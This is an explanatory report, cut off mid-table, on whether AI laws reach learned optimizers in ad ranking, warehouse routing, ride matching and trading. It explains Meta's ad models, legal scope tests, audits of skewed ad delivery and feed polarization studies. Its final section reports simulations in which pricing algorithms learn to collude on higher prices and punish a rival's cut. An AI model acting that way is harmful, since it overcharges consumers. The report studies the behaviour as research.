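# Do AI laws cover the optimizers inside advertising, logistics and trading systems?

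## What does it mean for an AI law to miss an optimizer?

A learned optimizer is software that a company trains on data to pick the output that scores best on a set objective, such as clicks, delivery time or profit. Such software determines which advertisement appears on a phone, which aisle a warehouse robot takes and when a trading firm sells. AI safety researchers also use "optimizer" for a neural network that develops its own goals during training, but here the term refers only to software whose objective comes from the company.

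Laws specifically about artificial intelligence are recent. The most comprehensive, the European Union's AI Act, entered into force in August 2024. Every such law has a scope, the set of systems, models, uses or companies it covers. Whether an optimizer is covered often depends on details of how it works, and advertising is the best-documented case.

### One ad impression

The industry calls a single showing of an ad to one person an impression. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the process behind it starts when an advertiser picks a business objective, an audience and the content of the ad. The advertiser can also set a bid, the amount it will pay for a given event. In an example from Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers, a campaign for an app can aim to spend about $10 per thousand views or $10 per installation. If the goal is installations,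 Facebook delivers the ad to people who are more likely to install the app. Models estimate who those people are from past behavior, without anyone listing them.

An ad platform has milliseconds to fill a slot as someone scrolls toward it. It cannot run its best models on every ad, so it narrows the choices in stages. *GRACE* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. The platform first checks that the person fits each advertiser's targeting rules, then a fast retrieval step keeps a much smaller set of ads, and heavier ranking models score those. Meta (2024) reports that retrieval cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand.

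For each surviving ad, the ranking models estimate the chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants. If the advertiser wants a purchase, the models multiply the estimated chance of a click by the estimated chance of a purchase given a click. *MARCO* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's ad models, describes this split as standard in the industry for over a decade. The inputs include the time, the device, the ad's content and the person's history. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, reports experiments with sequences of 500 to 5,000 past actions per user.

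Then comes an auction. Meta multiplies the bid by the estimated action rate, adds a score for the quality of the ad (which falls if, for example, people keep hiding it), and shows the ad with the highest total:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

Suppose two shops compete for the slot and both pay per purchase. The figures below are invented. They are per thousand impressions, which avoids small decimals and follows the convention in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025).

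| | Ad A, running shoes | Ad B, phone case |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per purchase | $20 | $8 |
| Predicted click rate | 2% | 3% |
| Predicted purchase rate after a click | 5% | 10% |
| Predicted purchases per 1,000 impressions | 1 | 3 |
| Bid × predicted purchases | 20 | 24 |
| Quality term | +3 | +1 |
| Total value | 23 | 25 |

Ad B wins with less than half the bid because the models predict three times as many purchases from it. If enough people had hidden ad B to push its quality term down to −2, its total would be 22 and the shoe ad would appear instead.

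*UGR* (2026) describes a ranking system for online shopping that, like Meta's, adds the two terms, here an ad's bid times its predicted click rate and a recommendation score. The winner in that system pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Under that rule, ad B's advertiser would pay about $7.33 per purchase instead of $8. The predictions therefore affect prices as well as winners, and Xiong and colleagues report that Meta's predictions also affect both.

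Much of this procedure involves no learning. An engineer wrote the steps that multiply, add and compare totals, while the predicted rates and the quality score come from machine learning. So a lawyer who asks whether "the system" counts as AI has to decide whether the system is one model or the whole pipeline, which Meta says can contain hundreds of interacting models.

After seeing an ad, a person may scroll past, hide it, click or buy. The platform logs the result and trains its models on it, and Instagram tells its users that the predictions improve as more people view ads, give feedback and buy. What the platform logs as a success affects which ads it shows. Shen and colleagues found that taps on an ad's call-to-action button led to a purchase or similar result at nearly four times the rate of likes and comments, yet the standard model counted them all as clicks. It overrated ads that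 attract likes, and those ads displaced others that were more likely to sell. Nobody had decided that this should happen, and the overall accuracy figures looked healthy because overrating some ads and underrating others cancelled out.

The training data are also skewed. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) notes that the ads in such data are those the existing system selected. An ad that the model underrates gets few impressions, so little data is collected that could correct the error.

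### Five systems

Prediction followed by a choice that serves an objective is a common pattern well outside advertising. Five systems make useful test cases, since they differ in whom they affect and how directly:

- A social platform's ad-ranking model supplies the predicted rates for the auction just described. It is one kind of recommender system, software that selects and orders the posts, products or advertisements a person sees.
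- A warehouse robot-routing planner chooses paths so that goods arrive quickly and robots do not block one another. Amazon Robotics built *DeepFleet* (2025), a suite of models for this sort of coordination, from the movement data of hundreds of thousands of robots.
- A shift scheduler forecasts how busy a workplace will be and ranks workers for the available shifts, perhaps by past punctuality or sales. Its objective is typically cost or coverage, but its output settles who gets paid hours.
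- A trading firm's forecasting and execution model predicts short-term price movements and then splits and times orders to profit from them. It can place orders far faster than a person could approve them one by one.
- A telecom bandwidth allocator predicts traffic on a network and shares out capacity to keep delays low. It handles data packets and not people, though people will notice if an emergency call fails to connect.

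### Three ways to be missed

A law's definition of AI may exclude the system entirely. The EU definition depends on whether a system infers how to generate its outputs, and the European Commission interprets it in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the guidelines exclude systems that improve mathematical optimization, such as a telecommunications program that optimizes bandwidth allocation. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) suggests that even machine-learning models may be excluded if they predict satellite network traffic for the same purpose. The bandwidth allocator might then not legally be an "AI system", even though it learns from data much as the ad ranker does.

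A law can also define AI broadly enough to include an optimizer but impose no requirements on it. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), since revised to discuss the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, Schuett observes that the proposal concentrated on high-risk applications and put almost no requirements on the rest. Schuett calls the term AI in that proposal an "empty shell" because the substance lay in its annexes of techniques and uses. On that reading, a robot-routing planner could legally count as an AI system without its operator having any obligations under the proposal.

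Rules that apply to models, rather than to systems or uses, can also exclude an optimizer by setting a test of size or generality. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives two examples of legal categories for the most advanced models: "dual-use foundation models" in US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked, and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU Act. Tests for such categories are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP, for floating-point operations), the model's ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, or both. A model that only forecasts prices fails a generality test, regardless of its size or how much money depends on its forecasts.

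These failures need different fixes. Broadening the definition of AI would change nothing for a robot planner that already meets it if the law imposes no duties on that planner, and a trading model excluded by a generality test would still be excluded under a lower compute threshold. Several laws can also miss the same system for several reasons, so "AI law doesn't cover it" is usually too coarse a claim to be worth debating.

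Other laws may also apply to an optimizer that an AI law misses. In June 2022 Meta settled a case that the US Department of Justice had brought on behalf of the federal housing department under the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Under the settlement, Meta designed a system that compares the mix of people eligible to see a housing ad with the mix who actually see it, by age, gender and estimated race or ethnicity. The system then adjusts the ad's standing in the auction to narrow the difference. That is a fairly deep intervention in a learned optimizer, and it required no AI statute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) likewise point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that many foreseeable harmful uses of AI, including identity fraud, are already illegal. The Meta settlement has limited reach, though, because the company planned its new system only for housing, employment and credit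 ads in certain markets, which leaves a great many ads ranked as before.

### Where to draw the line

Lawmakers can set the scope of an AI law in at least four ways. Compute-based scope covers a model if its training used more than a stated amount of computation. Capability-based scope covers a system based on what it can do. Use-based scope depends on what someone uses the system for, or in which sector. Entity-based scope depends on features of the company, such as its size or research spending.

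The case for using training compute to set a law's scope is largely administrative. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that training compute is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and that it correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. That correlation doesn't show that a language model and an ad ranker trained with equal compute are equally capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor entity-based scope for the developers of the most advanced models, with $1 billion a year of spending on AI research and development as an illustrative trigger. They explicitly do not consider how to regulate narrow machine-learning systems, which include most optimizers.

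Schuett offers six tests of a legal definition that can help in judging between such options. The first two are whether it is over-inclusive, taking in cases that do not need regulating given the law's objective, or under-inclusive, leaving out cases that the law should have included. The definition must also be precise enough to show clearly whether a case falls under it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. It should be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and the information they typically have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

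The six requirements do not carry equal legal weight. Schuett bases the bar on over-inclusive definitions on the principle of proportionality, which binds EU lawmakers. He bases precision and understandability on legal certainty in the EU and the vagueness doctrine in the US. A court can strike down a rule that violates these principles. Practicability and flexibility are only good legislative practice.

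By this measure, Schuett argues, "AI" is a poor term for defining what a law covers. Existing definitions include game-playing programs that don't need regulating. Some also exclude systems that fail to achieve their goals, so they would not cover a driverless car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians. Definitions based on applications score better, since lawmakers often want to reduce a risk specific to one application. Definitions based on capabilities are less precise. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but only the robot is likely to injure somebody. Schuett finds that both approaches are under-inclusive when used alone, and so recommends combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition in law enforcement that relies on a particular training method. Schuett admits that the scoring of existing AI definitions is subjective, and the paper does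 not score training compute or company size.

Use-based drafting can also cover too much. HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions materially affect access to employment, among other things. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that an employer who merely posts a vacancy on social media might have had to write one, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the post. They treat this as close to absurd, but skewed delivery of job ads is one of the problems Meta built its new system to correct. Even where its target was reasonable, the rule would have done badly on practicability, because part of the duty would have fallen on an employer who cannot see inside the ranking model.

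Both inclusiveness tests depend on a law's purpose. Omitting ad rankers and bandwidth allocators from a statute against AI-assisted bioweapons is not a gap. The EU Act has a much wider aim, which the European Commission describes as a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Leaving an optimizer out of the Act is a defect only if the optimizer can harm one of these, which depends on what such systems can do and what they have done so far.

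## How capable are the optimizers in advertising, logistics and trading?

Ad ranking has the fullest public record, mostly because Meta's engineers write about it. Their largest model is the Generative Ads Model (GEM), a foundation model for advertising, meaning a large model that a company trains centrally and then uses for many tasks. Nearly all the performance figures for GEM come from Meta, and most figures on other operators' systems likewise come only from the operators themselves.

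### Meta's central ads model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta’s Generative Ads Model (GEM)*, credit GEM with improving conversions (such as purchases and app installations) by 18.9% and click-through rate by 12% across Meta's apps. They report further lifts in conversions over the past year among what they call targeted users: 5.8% on Facebook, 4.1% on Instagram and 1.6% outside Meta's own apps.

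Nobody outside Meta can check these figures. Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, notes that the company gives no baseline or period for the 18.9%. Meta also doesn't say whether the figure comes from A/B tests, in which a platform gives randomly chosen users different versions of a system. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, claimed much smaller gains, crediting the new model with about 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook in one quarter. The 18.9% may combine the gains from several launches, since four successive gains of 4.4% would compound to roughly that, but this is a guess. Even small gains are worth a lot to Meta, whose advertising revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $63.06 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*.

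Before the 2026 version, each part of Meta's apps and each advertising objective had its own prediction system. Meta now trains GEM on data from all these parts and objectives together, and it predicts both clicks and conversions. GEM takes too much time and computing power to run every time someone scrolls, so Meta uses it mainly to train the smaller models that rank ads live. Those models learn to reproduce GEM's predictions, a technique called distillation, and also receive some of its internal representations.

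Meta also moves much of the computation out of the live auction. Its paper *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a large offline model that processes thousands of a person's past actions and condenses them into an embedding, a list of numbers that other models can use. The offline model receives no information about particular ads, so Meta can store the embedding and reuse it for every ad. When an ad slot comes up, a lighter model combines the stored embedding with the person's latest actions and the candidate ads.

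Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that GEM has trillions of "sparse" parameters and billions of "dense" ones. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The sparse ones are entries in huge lookup tables covering things such as users and ads, and each prediction uses only the few entries relevant to it. The dense ones make up the neural network that does most of the calculation. A trillion-parameter recommender therefore has a much smaller neural network than a trillion-parameter language model.

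Training GEM takes several thousand of the latest GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Meta quadrupled the amount of training computation in twelve months, but it has not published the total or disclosed how long it trains GEM. One of GEM's optimized low-level programs runs at 1,145 trillion operations a second on a single GPU, close to the chip's limit. If we assume that Meta uses 4,000 GPUs and that they average 22% of that rate, which is within the efficiency range Meta reports, they would perform about 9 × 10²² operations a day. At that rate, they could train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, in about four days. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes a chip that Meta designed in-house for training ranking and recommendation models, which suggests that the company expects to train more of them.

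### From a history of actions to a prediction

The idea of scaling up recommenders this way largely comes from *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024), another paper from Meta. Older recommenders relied on thousands of features, many of which engineers designed by hand, such as a person's past click rate on sports videos. Zhai and colleagues instead used the sequence of events in a person's history, predicting each event from all the earlier ones, roughly as a language model predicts the next word in a sentence.

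Take an invented user whose recent history looks like this:

running-shoe ad → skipped → trail-race video → watched to the end → phone-case ad → clicked → rain-jacket ad → ?

1. The platform lists what it showed the person and what the person did, in order of time, so that items and actions alternate.
2. It merges slower-changing facts, such as the creators the person follows, into the same list at the point where they changed. It drops most hand-built statistics, because a large enough network can work out a click rate on sports videos from the list.
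3. A lookup table turns each entry into a list of numbers. A language model's table has around 100,000 fixed entries, whereas a large recommender's has billions and gains new ones every minute.
4. The network weighs past events by how relevant they are, using a mechanism called attention. The trail-race video may get a high weight when the candidate is a rain jacket, and the phone case a low one.
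5. To rank the rain-jacket ad, the system puts it at the end of the list and predicts the next action. To find candidates in the first place, the system predicts which item the person would respond to well.
6. During training, software compares the predictions along the whole list with what the person really did and adjusts the parameters. One pass over a long history provides many training examples, which is far cheaper than processing each impression separately.

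Zhai and colleagues' network design, HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Units), is a modified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Standard attention rescales its weights to sum to one, which makes it hard to tell someone who has watched fifty trail-race videos from someone who has watched two. HSTU omits that rescaling because the number of similar past events is a strong clue to how interested a person is.

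The knowledge in such a model is mostly about behavior. One offline test measured how often an item that a person went on to engage with was among the model's top 100 suggestions. The rate was 29.0% for Meta's older system, 36.9% for the full new model, and 11.6% for a version that had only the content of the items, without the record of people's actions.

### What more computation buys

In A/B tests on a large internet platform, the new ranking model raised the main engagement measure by 12.4% and the main consumption measure by 4.4%. Only the first figure appears in the paper's abstract. Still, the older system was a demanding baseline, since hundreds of people had refined it over several years.

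The more influential result concerned scale. Older models stopped improving at around 200 billion parameters, while the new ones kept improving up to 1.5 trillion. For ranking, Zhai and colleagues fitted this curve to their results:

normalized entropy = 0.549 − 0.0053 × ln(training computation)

Normalized entropy measures the error in predicted probabilities, relative to always guessing the average rate, so lower is better. Doubling the computation lowers it by about 0.0037. The paper says that a reduction of 0.001 generally improves headline metrics by 0.5%, so each doubling should be worth a little under 2%. That is a good return for a company with Meta's revenue, but every further step costs twice as much as the last. (The abstract calls the relationship a power law, although the fitted curve is logarithmic.)

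The trend held across a thousandfold range of computation. At the top of that range, a year of training used about as much computation as the entire training of GPT-3 (roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP) or Meta's LLaMa-2. The paper measures computation per year because these models train continuously on new data and never reach a final version. Two years later, Meta reported a similar curve for its ads models, with no sign of levelling off.

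Outsiders can check part of this. On a public dataset of book reviews, a large HSTU model beat a standard transformer-based recommender by 65.8% on one measure of ranking quality. But Zhai and colleagues warn that tests on public data differ significantly from industrial conditions. The results that anyone can reproduce are therefore the least useful for judging the deployed system.

### Recommenders that generate their answers

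GEM and HSTU borrow methods from language models but still mostly score existing candidates. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built a system that generates recommendations instead. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes this system as a single model that replaces the usual retrieval and ranking stages.

Kuaishou has billions of videos, too many for each to have its own "word" in the model's vocabulary, so it gives each video a three-part code. To create the codes, software summarizes each video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames, and places videos that appeal to the same people close together. The first part of the code puts the video in a broad group, and the other two parts narrow it down. OneRec generates a code one part at a time, much as a chatbot generates words, and the system looks up the matching video. The developers also use reinforcement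 learning, in which a separate reward model scores OneRec's suggestions and OneRec is trained to make suggestions that score higher.

In the 2025 report, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main app and its Lite version. It increased the time people spent in the main app by 0.54% and in Lite by 1.24%, at 10.6% of the operating cost of the older pipeline. These gains aren't directly comparable with Meta's 18.9%, because the measures are quite different and time spent in an entire app is hard to increase. Kuaishou is again the only source. The report acknowledges that nobody has a clear definition of a good recommendation and counts hundreds of competing goals inside the company's systems, so someone still has to choose what the reward model rewards.

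YouTube started from a general language model instead of training a recommender from scratch. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and one of its coauthors, Devansh Tandon of YouTube, gave a 2025 talk on the work titled *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*. Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose models. YouTube first gives every video a code, as Kuaishou does, and adds the codes to the language model's vocabulary. It then continues training the model on about 260 billion tokens (words, word fragments and video codes). Half the training examples are watch histories, and half link the codes to titles, topics and transcripts. Finally, it trains the model to predict which video a user will click next, favoring clicks that score well on a reward that engineers wrote by hand.

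The models are small by chatbot standards. The largest has about 4.2 billion parameters, of which some 900 million are active in any one calculation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If that model went through the whole second stage, this implies around 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or less than 1% of GPT-3's total. The estimate leaves out the training of the original language model, which YouTube got more or less for free. The new model had a hundred times as many dense parameters as YouTube's previous one but took about the same compute to train for the retrieval task, because it needed fewer examples. It is in production, according to He and colleagues, and supplies candidates for both long and short videos.

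### Robots and drivers

Logistics models are much smaller. In July 2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet along with its millionth warehouse robot, and said the software would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. The technical paper on *DeepFleet* instead evaluates how well four model designs predict robot movements. Each design forecast the next 60 seconds from the robots' recent positions, goals and loads on seven warehouse floors that were not in its training data.

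| Design | Parameters | Training data, robot-hours | Average position error | Error in predicted congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The largest model was the worst on both measures, and the one with 13 million parameters did fairly well. The models had different amounts of training data, which makes them harder to compare, but design clearly mattered more than size. The best model used each robot's immediate surroundings, while the worst treated the entire floor as an image. The researchers estimate that a graph-floor model with a billion parameters would need about 10²² FLOP, or a few weeks of computing on a small cluster.

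These models learn to imitate how the robots already move, which cannot by itself make the robots faster. A planner has to use the forecasts, for instance to send a robot around a jam before it forms. Amazon lists adaptive routing among the intended uses. The 10% figure presumably reflects such a system, but Amazon has published no method for it.

Lyft's ride matching is a clearer example of a learned optimizer in logistics. In 2021, Lyft began using a model that continually estimates each driver's future earnings, and it uses those estimates to match drivers and riders more efficiently. A driver may get a slightly more distant passenger if the trip ends somewhere busy. Lyft's researchers tested the change by switching between the old and new methods over several weeks in most of its markets, and estimated that it added more than $30 million a year in revenue. Lyft measured this gain itself,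 but it described its method.

### Trading

Trading firms publish far less. A price forecast loses its value once competitors trade on it, whereas Meta can describe GEM in detail without sharing its data.

Most of what trading firms disclose is about their hardware. XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm based in London, said in late 2024 that its research cluster had more than 25,000 GPUs and 650 petabytes of storage. That is several times as many GPUs as Meta reports for training GEM, but the chips may be older, and the cluster could be used to train thousands of small models rather than one big one. Jane Street, a New York firm, launched a public forecasting contest in 2024 using real market data with the names of the inputs removed. Contestants learned what kind of problem the firm works on, but nothing about how well its own models perform. A GPU count shows that a firm expects computation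 to be profitable, but not how large or accurate a model is or how much freedom it has to place orders.

### Choosing from a fixed set

All of these systems choose from options that their operators define. An ad ranker outputs probabilities for ads that advertisers have submitted. A robot in *DeepFleet* can move forward, rotate, load or unload, or wait. In simulation, a simple rule makes it wait if another robot has already reserved its path. Even recommenders that generate their answers can only pick from an existing catalogue. YouTube's model produces a code that matches no video less than 5% of the time, and He and colleagues count this as an error.

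No published work shows one of these optimizers making plans outside its task, such as finding a new tool or working around an instruction. Operators have had little reason to test for this, so the lack of evidence alone is a weak reason to think it doesn't happen. A stronger reason is that a model whose only output is a click probability has no means of carrying out such a plan.

An optimizer limited to a fixed set of choices can still produce unwanted results. Meta's standard ad model, for example, favored ads that attract likes over ads that sell. Optimizers may also be starting to work over longer periods. Zhai and colleagues suggest that training on whole histories could connect a recommendation to what happens to the person much later, which they offer as a way to reduce clickbait and fake news. If the operator rewards clicks, the same ability could help a system build a habit that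 produces clicks over months.

YouTube's model is a less clear case because it began as a general language model. After the second stage of training, it could still write free text and pick up a simple task from a few examples. The last stage specialized it for choosing videos. Such a system is narrow because of that final training and how YouTube uses it, and the underlying model may be capable of more.

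## What effects of these optimizers have been measured?

Researchers have measured who receives ads on Facebook, what Twitter's ranking shows people, and how gasoline margins changed in Germany once stations could buy pricing software. The main evidence on trading algorithms comes from simulations, and there is even less evidence that recommenders learn to change what people want. None of this work covers warehouse planners, shift schedulers or bandwidth allocators. That gap may reflect what researchers can access more than how much harm these systems do, since anyone can buy a $20 ad and see who receives it, but an experiment in a warehouse needs the owner's permission.

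### Who gets to see a job ad

Early reporting on discrimination in online advertising was about targeting. In 2016 ProPublica managed to run housing ads on Facebook that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues asked whether an ad's audience could be skewed even if the advertiser excluded nobody. Facebook was then arguing that the US housing department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system played any part in discrimination.

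The researchers bought ads like any other customer, spending over $8,500 on hundreds of ads that received millions of impressions. In the main comparisons, they ran several ads at the same time with the same audience and bidding strategy, changing only the content and the link, so that competition from other advertisers would affect all the ads equally. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers used public voter records to build audiences that let them estimate it.

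The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. The audience for the lumber ads was about 90% male and 70% white. In the most extreme cases, the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads varied less, from about 51% to 72% Black, depending on the property.

The skew probably arose because Facebook's software classified the images and predicted who would be interested, rather than because it responded to viewers' clicks. To test this, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures about 98% transparent, so that a person would see a white square but software could still read the image. When the ads were open to all US users, the "male" squares went to an audience that was about 60% men and the "female" squares to one that was about 45% men, much the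 same as for the visible pictures. Viewers couldn't see any difference between the squares, so their reactions could not explain the skew.

Budget also affected who saw the ads. The audience for identical ads was over 55% men on very low budgets and under 45% men on high ones, apparently because other advertisers bid more to reach women. Some skew would therefore probably remain even if the predictions ignored gender.

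Ali and colleagues do not claim that all lumber ads are delivered this way, and they distinguish skewed delivery from discrimination, since few people would object to cosmetics ads reaching mostly women. They measured only who saw the ads, and it is unknown how many people missed out on a job or a home as a result.

### What the settlement changed

In the case that Meta settled in June 2022, the Justice Department alleged that the company's algorithms relied partly on traits such as race and sex to decide who received housing ads. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to drop a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's chosen audience, and to build the correction system described earlier, which it calls the Variance Reduction System.

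"Variance" here is the gap between the mix of people who could have seen an ad and the mix who did:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

Variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience's impressions and its share of the ad's impressions. If women account for 50% of the audience's impressions but 60% of the ad's, the differences for women and men are both 0.1, so the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads by gender and 81% by estimated race. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would run until June 27, 2026.

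Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the first fully independent test of Meta's correction, reported in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of ads for things like golf, hair products and university courses, each for a day on a $20 budget. They labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the correction on. In the 18 tests that measured race, variance was always above 10% without the correction, while with it variance fell below 10% in every test and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender was mostly under 5% even without the correction.

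Meta doesn't publish the mix of people eligible to see an ad, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the corrected ads. This method partly guarantees that the corrected ads will look close to the eligible mix. Still, ads for golf and for hair products reached similar audiences, as the system is meant to ensure.

On average, corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of it. The settlement does not forbid this effect, which is known as leveling down. The settlement also counts views rather than individuals, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance by gender.

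The targets also count every ad equally, regardless of how many impressions it receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues say the terms allow this, but they don't allege that Meta has done it.

The system seems to do much less for job and credit ads, which Meta included voluntarily. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without correction, 43–44% Black when the ad was labeled as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was labeled as a job or credit ad. This evidence is limited because the comparison used only one ad, repeated three times, but it suggests that the system corrected delivery much more strongly where a court could enforce the correction. The system doesn't cover education ads, although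 *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) raised the concern that ads for other kinds of opportunity may also be delivered in a discriminatory way.

European bodies have since reached similar conclusions about job ads. Dotto, writing for CNN, reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women. The ruling followed tests by the campaign group Global Witness. A lawyer interviewed in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* explains that the group advertised real vacancies with gender-neutral pictures and wording, so neither can explain the skew. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that France's rights watchdog found indirect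 sex discrimination in October 2025, a ruling Meta rejects.

### Feeds and political hostility

A feed's effects on people are harder to measure than who sees an ad, and the results are more mixed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied Twitter, now X, in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

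The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations (SD), and angrier by 0.47 SD. Among political tweets, anger was 0.75 SD higher. Readers felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets (0.17 SD). By the usual conventions, these effects are modest, except for the increase in anger in political tweets.

Twitter users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So the system did well on its objective while selecting political tweets that its users said they valued less.

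Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what people said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. The amount of hostility in the feed toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. It is therefore not clear that ranking by what people say they want would reduce division, though the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

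The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one at a time, which people don't do when scrolling. A larger problem is that a reaction to a tweet may last only a few hours.

The best-known evidence against lasting effects comes from the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and measured their attitudes between two weeks and three months later. Milli and colleagues report that the change had no significant effect on affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters). A related Facebook experiment on exposure to politically like-minded sources also found no effect on polarization.

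These null results deserve a lot of weight because the researchers had the platforms' cooperation and tested the real ranking against a real alternative. But switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects could cancel out. The experiments also changed only the participants' feeds. If ranking by engagement leads politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, those posts appear in chronological feeds too, so this kind of experiment can't detect that effect.

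*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed how much of one kind of political post people saw on X. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American partisans completed the ten-day experiment using a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

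Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers equate each shift to roughly three years of change in American polarization, but both intervals nearly reach zero, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the final one.

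Piccardi and colleagues showed that the amount of hostile content matters, at least briefly and among partisans during an election season, which is compatible with the 2020 results. They did not test whether engagement ranking increases that amount, because they never compared X's ranking with an unranked feed. Milli and colleagues did find more hostility in the ranked feed. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. An optimizer might therefore amplify hostility mainly by favoring politics. If so, a platform would lose little engagement by penalizing hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement, although their experiment might have missed a small one.

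### How a pricing algorithm punishes a price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. This result held across different costs, levels of demand and numbers of sellers.

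The learning method, Q-learning, works from a table. For every situation, here the prices both sellers charged yesterday, the table holds an estimate of how much each possible price would earn from now on. After each round, the algorithm updates the entry for the price it chose:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (today's profit + δ × best value available tomorrow)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest value but sometimes tries another at random, and nobody programs it to cooperate or retaliate.

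In an invented market with two sellers, A and B, each unit costs $2 to supply, and each seller sells 14 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price units a day. If each chooses its most profitable price given the other's, both end up charging $6 and make a daily profit of $32 each. At $8 they would each make $36, the most they can jointly make. But each would then have a reason to undercut the other, because a seller that cut its price to $6.50 would make $40.50 that day if its rival stayed at $8.

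Suppose both algorithms have learned to charge $8, and an experimenter forces A to cut its price once. A typical learned response would look like this:

| Day | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $36.00 | $36.00 |
| 1 (forced cut) | $6.50 | $8.00 | $40.50 | $27.00 |
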